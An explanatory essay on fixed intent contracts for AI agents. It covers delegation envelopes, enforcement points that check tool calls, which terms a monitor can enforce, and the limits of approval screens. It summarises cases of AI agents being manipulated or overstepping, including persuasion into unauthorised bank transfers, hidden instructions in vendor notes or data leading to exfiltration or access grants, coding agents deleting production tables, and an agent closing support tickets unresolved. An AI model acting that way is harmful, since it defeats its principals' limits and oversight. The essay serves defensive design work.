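# Fixed intent contracts for AI agents: what a principal can specify in advance and what cannot be specified

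## What an intent contract is and why one would fix it in advance

An intent contract is a statement of goals, limits and permissions that a principal fixes before an AI agent starts work and that the agent cannot revise. The principal is the person or organisation the agent works for. The agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions through tools. It can send an email or make a payment itself, whereas a chatbot only writes text for someone else to act on. The subject draws on computer security, the law and economics of contracts, and AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what people want.

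### The terms of a contract

Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, use the example of asking an agent to rebook a trip because the vendor has moved the meeting. The request leaves nearly everything open, including how much more the trip may cost and whether the agent may buy a ticket or only suggest one. The version they write out has a goal term, which is that the traveller must arrive before the meeting starts. It also sets limits on what the agent may do to achieve that goal. Without approval, the agent must not exceed a declared cap on the fare increase, change the cabin class or touch an international itinerary. Computer scientists call such a limit a safety property, meaning that any violation can be identified at a definite moment in a single run. The version also includes permissions, which cover the tools, data and resources the agent may use. The agent may read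 the booking record and the current travel policy, query airline prices less than fifteen minutes old, place a hold on a fare and draft a notification.

Armesto and Kolb sort the same content under meaning, evidence, method and authority, and from it they define the delegation envelope, the set of actions the agent may take without asking. If A is everything the agent could do, the envelope is

D = {a ∈ A : σ(a) ∧ ε(a) ∧ π(a) ∧ ι(a)}

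An action a belongs to D only if it passes all four tests: it fits the task as specified (σ), rests on admissible evidence (ε), follows a permitted method (π) and falls within the agent's authority (ι). The fare hold is inside D, and buying the ticket is outside. A fare increase close to the cap is at the boundary, so the agent asks. An action also includes who performs it, on what, through which tool and when, so the same notification can be allowed as a draft but forbidden as a sent message. The paper supplies a vocabulary but reports no experiments.

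### Fixed against the agent, before the work

"Immutable" here means that the agent cannot alter the contract, though the principal may still amend or revoke it. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) defines a mandate as a record that the principal creates by an act of authorisation and can withdraw. The threat model in Xiang's *Structural Enforcement of Goal Integrity in AI Agents via Separation-of-Powers Architecture* (2026) assumes that the language model may produce any output, including forged justifications, but cannot modify the rules while the system runs. In *Bounded Agents* (2026), the person who opens a session declares its intent beforehand, and that declaration can only narrow what the agent could already do. A badly drafted declaration may therefore make the agent less useful or fail to restrain it, but it cannot give the agent new access.

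Fixing the terms before work starts spares the principal from approving every action, which would defeat much of the purpose of delegating, as Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) point out in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*. Reading the logs afterwards helps an auditor but, as *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes, cannot prevent an irreversible side effect. An agent that works out its own limits as it goes does so while reading emails and web pages that strangers may have written. If the principal fixes the terms before any of that material arrives, and the agent cannot change them, strangers cannot change them through the agent.

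The drawback of committing early is that the principal does not yet know which calls the agent will make. For that reason, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* rates blanket approval of a tool or account before work begins as weaker than even the coarse consent people give when they link an app to an online account. To address this, the principal fixes the terms in advance, and a program between the agent and its tools, called the enforcement point, checks each action against them as the agent proposes it.

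### Prompts, training and access rights

Most principals already state their terms, usually in a prompt, the text that a language model receives as its instructions. But Ciliberto and colleagues observe that text cannot make an agent comply. The agent may misread the prompt, lose part of it, or follow something else that it reads later. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Authorization-Execution Gap Is a Major Safety and Security Problem*, describe how the original constraints are lost when one agent hands work to another. Armesto and Kolb want to replace the free-form prompt with a typed, versioned document, partly so that unfilled fields are visible.

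Training uses human feedback or written principles to make the model itself more inclined to follow instructions. Ciliberto and colleagues judge that this makes compliance more likely but does not guarantee it. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) reports how often a model's judgement failed in a public contest where participants tried to talk an AI banking agent into unauthorised transfers. On the easiest level, the rules outside the model blocked almost nothing, so the model's own judgement was the main obstacle. The model never requested the transfer in 202 of 788 attempts, and about three quarters of the attempts succeeded. The participants were self-selected and the test covered only one banking scenario, so the rate cannot be generalised to other agents.

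An ordinary access right limits what an agent may touch, but not the purpose it may touch it for. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (Salomon, Shaked and Noga, 2026) describes a software team whose developers had switched off command-by-command approval for their coding agents in environments that held credentials for production databases. During legitimate debugging, two agents deleted tables in production. Both were scratch tables that a developer had just made and meant to rebuild, so no production data was lost. But no control in place distinguished a scratch table from a critical one before the command ran. The case is anonymised and comes from employees of a security company, so it illustrates the problem but does not show how often it occurs.

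If the table had mattered, deleting it would have been an out-of-scope action, which is something the principal did not authorise, done during an otherwise legitimate task. The agent's access rights can permit such actions. In *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents*, Copty, Haiby and colleagues (2026) tested whether an explicit account of an agent's purpose helps a classifier recognise requests of this kind, using a benchmark of 887 samples across 35 agents. Given only the agent's raw configuration, the classifier scored 8% on out-of-scope requests by F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. Given a structured profile of the agent's mission, permitted tasks and prohibitions, it scored 76%. The same team designed the profile and the benchmark, so independent replication would matter. The classifier also still makes mistakes, and a purpose written in prose remains harder to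 enforce than a spending cap.

### Which half of the alignment problem a contract addresses

The specification problem is the difficulty of stating what one wants from an AI system so that a system satisfying the statement does what was meant. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) traces it to the difficulty of expressing high-level human goals in precise mathematical form. Designers instead use a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they want. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) describes a boat-racing game in which OpenAI rewarded a system for points. The system learned to circle the targets that earned points and never finished the race.

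Even when a goal is stated perfectly, one must still get the system to act on it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location, even though nothing was wrong with the stated goal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) connects failures like the boat example with "outer alignment" and failures like the coin example with "inner misalignment". Sources differ on what to call the overall problem. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reserves "specification problem" for the difficulty of stating what one wants and calls the other difficulty the generalization problem.

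An intent contract states what a principal wants, but it requires the principal to specify less than a reward function does. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain that a reward function assigns a value to every combination of situation and action. A principal writing a contract has to name one task and mark off some actions, but doesn't have to rank everything in between.

The contract does not make the agent adopt the goal. This matters less for limits and permissions, because an enforcement point can refuse a forbidden payment whatever the agent is pursuing. It matters a great deal for the goal term, because refusing bad itineraries does not produce a good one. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) locates both sources of misalignment, flawed specifications and wrongly learned goals, in the AI system rather than in the setting where people deploy it. A contract is part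 of that setting, so it can restrict what a misaligned system does without correcting the misalignment.

### Where the idea comes from

The oldest source is access control. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 design principles include giving a program only the privileges its job requires and checking every access. Mandatory access control went further by preventing programs from changing the rules that govern them. Xiang draws the comparison with agents, describing a move from hoping that they behave to a system that "enforces safety regardless of agent behavior". The word "contract" comes from software engineering, where Bertrand Meyer proposed design by contract in the 1980s. Under his approach, each routine has conditions that must hold before it runs, conditions it must establish by the end, and invariants it must preserve.

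Under agency law, an agent's authority comes from what the principal communicates to it, and the principal can generally withdraw that authority. Economists later studied the cost of delegation, which Jensen and Meckling (1976), as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) summarises them, divided into three parts: the principal's spending on monitoring, the agent's spending on assurances, and the residual loss from decisions that still differ from what the principal would have chosen. The same text maintains that an artificial agent has no interests of its own but that residual loss still occurs, as when an agent told to resolve support tickets quickly closes them unresolved. The premise about interests is open to dispute, since Xiang starts from experiments in which models pursued goals that no user had given them, but the loss in the ticket example can occur whether or not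 the agent has interests.

Proposals for AI agents followed in 2025 and 2026. Salomon and colleagues survey them: auditable chains of delegated authority, rules that a monitor enforces at runtime, and schemes that tie an agent's authority to the concrete operations of one task. Wu and colleagues call the underlying problem the authorization-execution gap, the difference between what the principal meant to authorise and what the agent actually does. They exclude malicious principals, tampering with the checking machinery and incompetent agents. They trace the remaining gap to three sources, which they illustrate with one booking. Alice asks for an economy seat from New York to Boston the next morning for under $250.

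- Her instruction is incomplete. It does not settle whether the $250 includes taxes and fees.
- Outside content can corrupt the work. The booking site displays a banner recommending business class for $40 more, and the agent treats the banner as Alice's own preference.
- The constraints can fragment. One agent picks an 8:00 departure, another picks an economy ticket at $235, and a booking service that never checks the budget adds $28 in charges. Alice pays $263, although each step looked acceptable by itself.

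A fixed contract can help with two of these three problems. The banner cannot change the terms, because the agent itself cannot change them, and an enforcement point that checks the final charge would stop the $263 payment if the contract caps the total. But fixing the contract leaves the ambiguity about taxes in place. Wu and colleagues argue that no check made only at the outset can catch all three problems. That supports checking during execution, but it doesn't justify leaving the terms unwritten.

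Enforcement also needs two conditions that checking the agent cannot ensure. The first is fidelity, which means that the records the enforcement point reads describe the world correctly. It fails if the booking service reports $235 but charges $263. The second is adequacy, which means that keeping the written terms secures what the principal meant to protect. It fails if Alice's cap covers only the listed fare.

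### Three positions on how far a contract can go

Uchibeke calls the distance between an agent's abilities and its proper conduct "an authorization problem, not an alignment problem". On this view, agents today resemble multi-user computers before role-based access control, and the remedy is a deterministic check before every tool call. The main evidence is the hardest level of the same contest, where none of 879 attempts succeeded. But the policy there granted no capabilities and set a spending limit of $0. The result confirms that persuasion cannot get past a rule that refuses everything, but it doesn't show how well a policy would hold while allowing useful payments. Uchibeke, who founded the company behind the tool, also qualifies the claim about alignment. The paper lists model alignment among four layers that a production system needs, and says the check cannot stop harmful side effects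 of authorised actions. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) questions the word "verified", because a check can establish that an action stays under budget and within the permitted files, but the user's intent, as reflected in the decision, is still an estimate.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield start from the premise that every contract is in practice incomplete, meaning that it does not settle what should happen in every situation. They regard the corresponding errors in AI objectives as "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". Human contracts still work because law and shared culture supply the missing terms. They therefore want alignment researchers to build systems that can fill gaps as people do, which no amount of enforcement can achieve.

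The third position is that a system should remain uncertain about what its principal wants, and defer. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) models a robot that can bypass human oversight or leave a person able to switch it off. If the person is somewhat rational and the robot is unsure what the person wants, the robot has an incentive to leave the switch alone. A fixed contract could remove this incentive, because an agent that took the written terms as the full account of its principal's wishes would no longer be uncertain about them.

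## Writing the goal, the limits and the permissions

The drafting of a fixed contract partly determines whether an agent has any reason to defer, because the terms can require it to stop and ask. Armesto and Kolb call this drafting "intent compilation", which turns a request that leaves most things open into a document that people other than the agent can inspect. They expect filling in missing terms to help more than giving the model extra time to think when a request is badly underspecified, but they offer this as a hypothesis to test.

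### From a request to four parts

In the trip-rebooking example, the drafter specifies what the principal is asking for, what evidence the agent may rely on, what method it may use and whose authority it acts under.

| Part | Terms for the rebooking | What can happen without them |
|---|---|---|
| What is asked | Names the traveller, booking and destination; arrival before the meeting starts; same cabin unless someone approves a change; if the meeting time is missing, ask | The agent finds a good flight for the wrong time |
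| What evidence counts | Current booking record, current travel policy, fares less than 15 minutes old; policy overrides preference | The agent relies on an outdated policy |
| What method is allowed | Retrieve the booking, check the policy, search, then hold a fare; release the hold if escalation fails | The agent leaves a hold on a fare nobody wants |
| Under whose authority | Act alone only under stated conditions, otherwise escalate; keep logs for 365 days | The agent finds the right flight and buys it without approval |

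These parts only partly match the division into goal term, limits and permissions. The goal term falls under what is asked, and most of the limits fall under authority, but the permissions are split between evidence (what the agent may read) and method (which tools it may use). If the meeting time is missing, a blank entry makes the gap visible, whereas an agent working from an ordinary prompt may guess the time.

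An action must pass all four tests to fall within the delegation envelope, so a good result on one cannot make up for failing another. The agent escalates or does nothing when an action falls outside the envelope.

### Running cases through the draft

Armesto and Kolb's sample contract lets the agent act alone if the flight is domestic, the cabin is the same and the fare rises by at most 200. The agent must escalate if the flight is international, the fare rises by more than 200 or the change creates a visa risk. Even when it acts alone, the agent only holds a fare and drafts a notification.

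- A domestic flight in the same cabin costs 150 more. It meets all three conditions, so the agent holds the fare and drafts the notification.
- A domestic flight in the same cabin costs 230 more. The agent escalates, even if this is the only flight that arrives in time.
- An international flight in the same cabin costs 80 more. The agent escalates, because the low price does not offset the failed condition.

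The draft has faults that show up in less obvious cases. A domestic flight that costs 150 more but changes the cabin meets neither the conditions for acting alone nor the conditions for escalating. The general definition of the envelope covers this case, because any action not inside the envelope is outside it, but a program that read only the two lists would have no rule to apply. A domestic change that keeps a traveller in the country past the end of a visa is on both lists. The draft therefore needs a default for actions that match no rule and an order of precedence for actions that match two. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, built a system that asks the user when no rule applies and follows the most restrictive rule when several do. *Permission isn't purpose*, a post by Sinha and Zaharia for the data company Databricks,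 describes a stricter default that denies anything the declared purpose does not permit.

Armesto and Kolb write that the agent should ask about an increase close to the cap, but their sample rule would allow an increase of 195 without asking. A principal who wants a margin has to write two numbers, for instance letting the agent act alone up to 180 and requiring it to ask from there to 200.

### Requiring more confidence for riskier actions

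So far each test has given a yes or a no. Some tests depend on judgement, such as whether an ambiguous email really means that the vendor moved the meeting. For these, Armesto and Kolb define a second envelope:

D^α = {a ∈ A : Pr[σ(a) ∧ ε(a) ∧ π(a) ∧ ι(a) | h, K] ≥ α(R(a))}

Here h is the history of the task so far, K is the contract and R(a) measures how serious action a is. The threshold α is the minimum confidence required for an action of that seriousness, and it never falls as seriousness rises. Suppose a principal requires a confidence of 0.90 to hold a fare and 0.99 to buy a ticket. If the probability that all four tests are satisfied is 0.95, the agent may hold the fare but not buy the ticket.

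The threshold applies to the four tests jointly, so it is stricter than it looks. If each test has a 0.97 probability of holding and the four are independent, the joint probability is only about 0.89, and even the fare hold falls short of the threshold. Armesto and Kolb also acknowledge that diagnostics of this kind can be miscalibrated or gamed, and an agent that supplied its own estimates would be partly deciding how far its authority extends. When a plain number such as the fare is available, a sharp condition avoids that problem.

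### Terms that cover sequences

Suppose the vendor moves the meeting twice. The first change costs 150 more and the second another 150. Each passes the cap of 200, but together they cost 300. Armesto and Kolb handle this by adding a condition G on the sequence as a whole:

D* = {(a₁, …, aₖ) : a₁ ∈ D₁ ∧ … ∧ aₖ ∈ Dₖ ∧ G(a₁, …, aₖ)}

Each action must lie within its own envelope, and the sequence must also satisfy G. If G caps the total increase at 200, the second change fails.

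A drafter could also fix this case by measuring the increase from the fare the company originally booked. The sample contract has the agent start from the current booking record, which contains the new fare after the first change, so the second increase looks like 150. Measured from the original fare, the increase is 300 and exceeds the ordinary cap. This fix works for one trip, but it would not catch ten separate trips that each cost 150 more. For those, the principal needs a running total.

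Some sequence terms involve no sums. In another of Armesto and Kolb's examples, an institution lets the same person draft payment instructions and approve payments, but not within one workflow. Sequence terms can also restrict the order of actions. *Sapien* (2026) presents a policy language in which the drafter lists the permitted sequences of tool calls. The system allows a call only if it and the calls before it could be the start of a permitted sequence. Policies can also carry values from one step to a later one, so a drafter could require the agent to hold only a fare that its search returned.

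A forbidden sequence of actions is hardest to spot when its last step looks harmless. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only summary totals to the external auditor. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has permitted the tool and approved the recipient, so only the file's origin makes the action forbidden. A limit on recipients would not block it. The limit has to cover anything derived from the raw rows, so a trusted program must record which file came from which.

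Asking a person to approve each step is a poor substitute for terms set in advance. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers judge requests from an agent, half of which were unsafe. About two thirds of the unsafe requests could be recognized as violations only from the earlier steps. The 20 people who saw a conventional prompt approved 66 of 120 unsafe requests, or 55%. Another 20 people saw the original restriction and a full log, and approved 39 of 120. A third group saw the same facts arranged around the consequence of the pending step and approved 29. The study was too small to establish that the rearrangement itself helped. The volunteers were also judging invented scenarios, so the rates could differ for people protecting their own data.

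### Budgets and endings

Armesto and Kolb mention search budgets and stop conditions without developing them. Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, make them central. They open with an engineering team that ran four research agents, two of which fell into a loop of asking each other for clarification. The loop ran unnoticed for eleven days and produced a bill of $47,000. Their contract has seven parts:

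C = (I, O, S, R, T, Φ, Ψ)

Ye and Tan's contract specifies the accepted inputs, the required output, the skills the agent may use, resource budgets, a duration, success criteria and termination conditions. For example, a principal might give a rebooking agent 20 fare searches and ten minutes. Exhausting any one budget ends the contract, even if the others are mostly unused. The contract can also end when time runs out, someone cancels it or an unrecoverable error occurs. Ye and Tan use the same structure to split a budget among several agents.

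Because these budgets track what the agent has used so far, a budget of 200 for extra fares would count both fare changes of 150. But the contract ends when the agent reaches the limit, without a question going to a person, and Ye and Tan leave to future work the question of when a contract requires human approval. Their monitor also counts consumption after each action, so to prevent an overspend, the drafter would have to require a check of the projected total before each fare change. Even exact notation can leave a boundary case unsettled, because one of their formulas treats spending exactly the budget as compliance and another treats it as a violation.

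Each success criterion φᵢ has a weight wᵢ, and the agent fulfils the contract when the weights of the criteria it has met add up to at least a threshold θ. Suppose a principal gives 0.4 to arriving before the meeting, 0.3 to keeping the same cabin and 0.3 to drafting the notification, and sets θ at 0.6. A flight that lands after the meeting then counts as a success if the cabin is the same and the notification is drafted. If the weights sum to 1, an indispensable criterion needs a weight greater than 1 − θ, though it is simpler to make it a separate requirement.

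In one experiment, two agents wrote and reviewed code for 70 programming problems. With a contract, they used 90% fewer tokens (the units of text by which providers bill) and solved 52.9% of the problems, compared with 60.0% without one. The difference in success rates could be due to chance. The contract allowed three rounds of revision instead of six, and agents with a contract could also see how much budget remained, so the experiment does not show which term reduced token use. It also did not test whether agents stay within their authority. Apart from input validation, the contract format has no place to specify which evidence the agent may trust.

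### Accepting more than one outcome

An agent that cannot find a suitable flight should have an acceptable way to say so. Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, builds this into what the paper calls a behavior contract, which has five parts:

b = (C, I, A, V, G)

C is the context, including who is calling and what evidence the decision requires. I is the request that triggers the agent, and A is the set of acceptable outcomes, any of which satisfies the contract. V is the procedure for grading what the agent did, and G sets the limits on time, cost and tool use. (This G is unrelated to the sequence condition above.) For the rebooking, A could include holding a suitable fare, reporting that the airline's system did not respond, or handing the case to a travel manager.

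Song has the drafter write separate conditions for abstaining, escalating and clarifying. An agent abstains when evidence is missing, stale or contradictory, escalates when an accountable person should decide, and asks for clarification when the request itself is ambiguous. If the contract combines these conditions, nobody can tell afterwards whether the problem was the evidence, the risk or the request.

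The format also separates a failed lookup from a lookup that succeeds and finds nothing. Song shows why with a small program that uses no language model and allocates 600 kilowatts of demand between two data centres. One has 400 kilowatts free, and the record for the other is missing. If the program treats the missing record as zero, a common coding shortcut, it reports a shortage of 200 kilowatts that may not exist. Under the contract, it reports insufficient evidence and names the site whose record is missing. A travel-booking agent could make the same mistake by reporting that no flights are available when the airline's service has timed out.

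If a contract accepts abstention, an agent could satisfy it by never deciding anything. Song therefore limits how many avoidable abstentions a release may have, meaning cases in which the agent declined to act although it had the evidence and authority to do so. The format does not include a program to enforce the terms or proofs about them. The figures in the second case study, on moderating product reviews, are invented for illustration. The format also covers a recurring business decision, so one traveller's wishes on a particular day can be stated only in the request.

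### Who writes the terms

An employee who uses a company's agent is not necessarily its principal. Copty and colleagues derive an agent's trusted purpose from the organisation's policies, the role the agent fills and the developer's configuration. They exclude the user's current request from that purpose and judge the request against it, so an employee could not raise the fare cap just by asking for a more expensive flight. A personal assistant is different because its user is the principal and has the best claim to write the limits.

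Yan tested how well people without a software background do this. In the study, 113 participants supervised a simulated day in which an assistant attempted 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading bank transactions. One group of 35 first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four categories, covering spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. This group then blocked about 40% of the unrequested actions, while people who approved or refused every action individually blocked about 60%. Participants in the rule-setting group had explicitly approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went through.

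These results count against broad standing rules more than against writing terms in advance. The spending category covered both a requested airport ride and the lounge pass. "Never" would have blocked the ride and "allow" would have permitted the lounge pass, so "ask" was a sensible choice. A contract for that day could have permitted the ride and nothing else. Yan also added participants to the rule-writing group after random assignment had ended, which somewhat weakens the comparison between groups.

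Alternatively, a developer can write the terms at design time, which Sinha and Zaharia recommend for agents that run without supervision. In their example, an agent checks the quality of data tables but also has a tool for granting people access to them, which it needs for other jobs. Its terms for the quality check allow it to read a table, require approval before it posts a summary and forbid it to grant access. In their demonstration, the data contained a hidden instruction to give an outside auditor access, and the policy blocked the attempt. This is a vendor's account of a single attack on its own product, but the reasoning behind the terms is sound because the developer knows what the job needs before any hostile text arrives. However, the developer cannot know what a particular user will want on a particular day. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) argue in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an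 Agent–Human Interaction Problem* that no user can list every permission beforehand either, because new sub-goals appear as the agent works.

Even when a person writes the rules, an AI system may determine what they mean in practice. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveys 21 proposals for letting users control an agent's permissions. In some, the user's text is itself the policy, or a conventional program translates the user's choices into one. In others, a model converts the user's plain language into rules. Five systems need no specification from the user and predict the policy from the context, which saves the user the most work but gives them the least control. A model that converts language into rules can also miss some of them. Wang, Li and Tian cite a rule generator with a recall of 70.96%, meaning that it missed nearly 30% of the necessary constraints.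 In Yan's own system, a model decides which tools each category covers, and a simulated "never" rule failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have.

For interactive work, Sinha and Zaharia let the agent draft the whole policy from the user's description and have the user approve it. This is convenient, but it brings back part of the problem the contract was meant to remove, because the agent's misreadings and text written by strangers can both enter the terms before they are fixed. Suppose the agent first reads an airline's web page with a line claiming that business travellers routinely accept increases of 500. The agent drafts a cap of 500, and the traveller skims the draft and approves it. The enforcement point then reliably applies the wrong cap, and no later check will find a violation.

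A contract can fail even without an attacker. In *Intent Contracts*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had a planning model write a short contract before each step. They found no reduction in unauthorised actions, because the model had already chosen the wrong objects when it wrote the terms.

Approving a draft helps only if the person notices what is wrong with it, and missing terms are harder to notice than the terms on the page are to judge. In both approval studies, participants approved many actions they should have stopped. Those studies tested the approval of single actions, so the error rate for whole drafts is unknown. If the agent is denied everything the draft does not permit, a forgotten permission causes only inconvenience, but this rule does not protect against a permission that is too broad.

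The order of work matters more. The agent can draft the contract from the principal's own words and trusted records before it opens any email or web page, and the approval screen can show those words verbatim beside the draft, as Hossain and colleagues' interface does for pending actions. The principal can also write the few most important terms, such as the fare cap and who may approve exceptions, and let the agent propose the rest.

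## Which terms a machine can check before an action

A principal can write a clear term that no enforcement point can check. A program can check "spend at most 200 more" by comparing two numbers, but whether an agent complies with "use these records only for treatment" depends on why it acts. A computer security result from 2000 explains much of the difference.

### What stopping a run can achieve

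Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) examines which rules a monitor can enforce if it watches a single run of a program and can only stop the program before a step that would break the rule. Firewalls and operating system access checks work this way, and so does an enforcement point that checks each of an agent's tool calls. Instead of stopping the agent, though, the enforcement point usually refuses the call and lets the agent try something else. According to Schneider, this difference does not change which rules a monitor can enforce.

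To enforce the rule that an agent must never send anything after reading the payroll file, a monitor has to track only whether the agent has read the file. Schneider calls such a monitor a security automaton, and this one has two states.

| Current state | Agent reads the payroll file | Agent sends something | Agent does anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not read | Allow, and change the state to "read" | Allow | Allow |
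| Read | Allow | Refuse | Allow |

If the agent sends a calendar invitation, reads the payroll file, adds up a column and then tries to email a colleague, the automaton allows the first three actions and blocks the email. It would block the email even if the message had nothing to do with payroll.

Schneider proved that monitors of this kind can enforce safety properties and nothing else. The proof follows from what the monitor lacks. It has information about one run only, so the rule must judge each run by itself. It has no information about the future, so once the beginning of a run is unacceptable, no continuation may make the run acceptable again. It also has to refuse at some particular step, so every unacceptable run must become unacceptable after finitely many steps. If P(σ) means that run σ is acceptable, the requirements about the future and about refusal are

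¬P(τ) ⇒ ¬P(τσ) for every continuation σ

¬P(σ) ⇒ ¬P(σ[..i]) for some step i

where τ is the beginning of a run and σ[..i] is the first i steps of σ. A rule that judges runs singly and meets both requirements is a safety property.

The ban on later repairs affects how rules should be drafted. A run violates the rule "enter every payment in the ledger afterwards" if it ends after a payment but before the entry. When the agent requests a payment, the monitor cannot determine whether the entry will follow. If the drafter instead forbids any payment that has no ledger entry yet, the monitor can check the rule from the record of past steps. Basin and colleagues (2012) place history-dependent access rules in this enforceable class.

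A monitor can enforce a rule only if the rule is a safety property, but it cannot enforce every safety property. Schneider gives the example of a rule that nobody may go without a resource for more than a set number of seconds. The violation happens at a definite moment, but stopping the program cannot prevent it because time keeps passing. If the rule counts program steps instead of seconds, the monitor can enforce it. A contract that requires an agent to answer every customer within an hour has the same problem, because refusing actions cannot produce an answer before the hour ends.

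The theorem also means that several monitors running side by side enforce all their rules together, so a drafter can write many simple terms instead of one complicated one. Similarly, enforcing a stricter rule also enforces any looser rule that it implies, although the stricter rule may block some harmless runs or, in the extreme case, all of them.

*ETAS* (2026), a programming language for agent systems, compiles a written contract into a monitor, so nobody needs to build the automaton by hand. It comes with a proof that the monitor accepts exactly the sequences of requests that the contract permits. If analysis shows before a program runs that the program cannot break the contract, the developer can remove the monitor without changing any successful run.

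### Amounts, recipients and times

Amounts and recipients are the easiest terms, because the request itself usually contains what the check needs. David, Guarnieri and Gervais (2026), in *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems*, work through a contract for an agent that looks for weaknesses in a client's website. The engagement letter covers all subdomains of the client's address. It permits only two types of web request, GET and HEAD, caps the total at 10,000 requests and allows reports to go only to the operator's dashboard. Before each action, the monitor checks five things:

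- the target is in scope
- the contract allows this kind of action
- no term explicitly forbids it
- the budget is sufficient
- any declared disclosure goes to an approved destination

In one example, the agent requests a page on the client's site and is redirected to a similar-looking address outside the client's domain. The monitor allows the original request but blocks the redirected one. Later, hidden instructions on a page lead the agent to try to send its findings to an outside server. The monitor blocks this too, without needing to detect the hidden instructions, because the destination is out of scope.

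David and colleagues prove that a program can always decide whether the next action is admissible. They also show that, under stated assumptions, no general procedure can determine in advance whether an agent will ever attempt a forbidden action. This is a reason to check actions one at a time, even if the agent has already submitted a plan.

The drafter must still make decisions about checkable terms. A subdomain can carry the client's name but point to servers that another company owns, and the engagement letter does not settle whether the agent may test those. Under a cap of 10,000 requests, the agent may make one more after 9,999, but the contract needs a rule for what counts as one request when a program bundles several together. A cap per minute requires counting requests over a moving window, which David and colleagues leave as an extension.

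An enforcement point can enforce a time limit that forbids an action, but not one that requires an action. If it has a reliable clock, it can check each request against "Make no requests after Friday" and refuse any made from Saturday on. It cannot enforce "Deliver the results by Friday" because refusing requests does not make the agent deliver the results.

### Outcomes

Computer scientists call "finish the report" a liveness property, meaning that something good must eventually happen. It is not a safety property, because no single step of a run can violate it. However long the agent has gone without finishing, it might still finish later. In Schneider's example, a customer has paid a service provider. An automaton can refuse every action except serving that customer, but the provider can comply by doing nothing.

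Some monitors can edit a run as well as stop it, and David and colleagues acknowledge that these can enforce certain requirements beyond safety. But such a monitor could guarantee a report only if it were able to write one.

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) restates the result that every condition on single runs combines a safety property with a liveness property. In "Finish the report without contacting the client," the safety property is that the agent never contacts the client, and the liveness property is that it eventually finishes the report. The enforcement point can block contact with the client, but the principal needs some other arrangement to get the report finished.

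A contract can combine a deadline with a refund. In an example from Ciliberto and colleagues, a family hires a travel agency's agent to book three nights and obtain a visa, and the enforcement system holds the agency's 300-euro fee. The system releases the fee only if the agent proves that the bookings are confirmed and the visa has been granted. If the visa is refused or 30 days pass, the system closes the contract and refunds the family. The requirement that no fee be released before the goal is met is a safety property, although the requirement to reach the goal is not.

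The refund requires more than stopping the agent, because time keeps passing after the agent stops. Ciliberto and colleagues therefore include a control routine that runs between the agent's calls and starts closing the contract while enough time remains. They prove that either payment or closure begins by the deadline, provided that there is a limit on how long the control routine can be interrupted. The proof does not cover whether the agent makes progress or whether the payment service completes the transfer.

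The same arrangement would work for a report if the principal can define "finished" as something a program can test, such as a file that contains every required section. That definition is a proxy, so the principal will not pay for a missing report but could still pay for a poor one.

### Influence

The rule "Nothing from the payroll file may influence this email" resembles the rule against sending after reading, but it is much harder to check. Suppose the agent reads the payroll file and then writes to staff that the company will hire two people in spring. The email contains no salaries, but the file still influenced it if the agent would have written something else had the figures been different. The monitor can't check this from its records, which cover only the run that took place.

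Clarkson and Schneider call conditions of this kind hyperproperties. They apply to the whole set of runs that a system could produce, whereas a safety property applies to each run separately. The classic version is noninterference. If T is the set of possible runs of a deterministic system, noninterference requires

∀t ∈ T ∃t′ ∈ T : secret(t′) = ∅ ∧ public(t′) = public(t)

For every run t, there must be another possible run t′ that has no secret inputs but looks the same to an outsider. A log of t cannot show whether t′ is possible. Limits on averages can raise the same difficulty. Clarkson and Schneider point out that a limit on the mean response time over all runs, unlike a limit on the mean within each run, is not a condition on single runs. A term requiring an agent to treat job applicants alike whatever their sex also requires comparing runs, because it concerns what the agent would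 have done with an identical application from someone of a different sex.

Adding restrictions to a system can make it violate an information-flow term it previously satisfied, which never happens with a safety property. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, choosing among them unpredictably. Its possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is, so it satisfies the rule that possible outputs must not depend on secrets. If the system is restricted to always output the secret bit, it breaks the rule, although it does nothing it could not do before. An enforcement point can cause a similar problem. If it blocks a hiring announcement whenever the payroll file shows that salaries exceed the budget, staff who know about this check can learn something about salaries from the missing announcement.

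An enforcement point can apply a cautious approximation, which is a safety property strict enough to rule out the influence. The two-state automaton is one. If it covers every way of sending, nothing from the file can reach anyone through the agent's messages after the agent has read it, but the agent can no longer send harmless messages either.

Labelling data is less drastic. A trusted program attaches a label such as "payroll" to a file, copies the label to whatever the agent derives from that file, and blocks labelled material from being sent to people who should not have it. But when data passes through a language model, nobody can reliably tell which parts of the output came from which input. As *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) explains, the only safe assumption at present is that the output carries every label in the input. After an agent has read the payroll file, a calendar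 and a web page, even a note about lunch carries all three labels. If this continues, everything ends up with every label, and the labels no longer distinguish anything.

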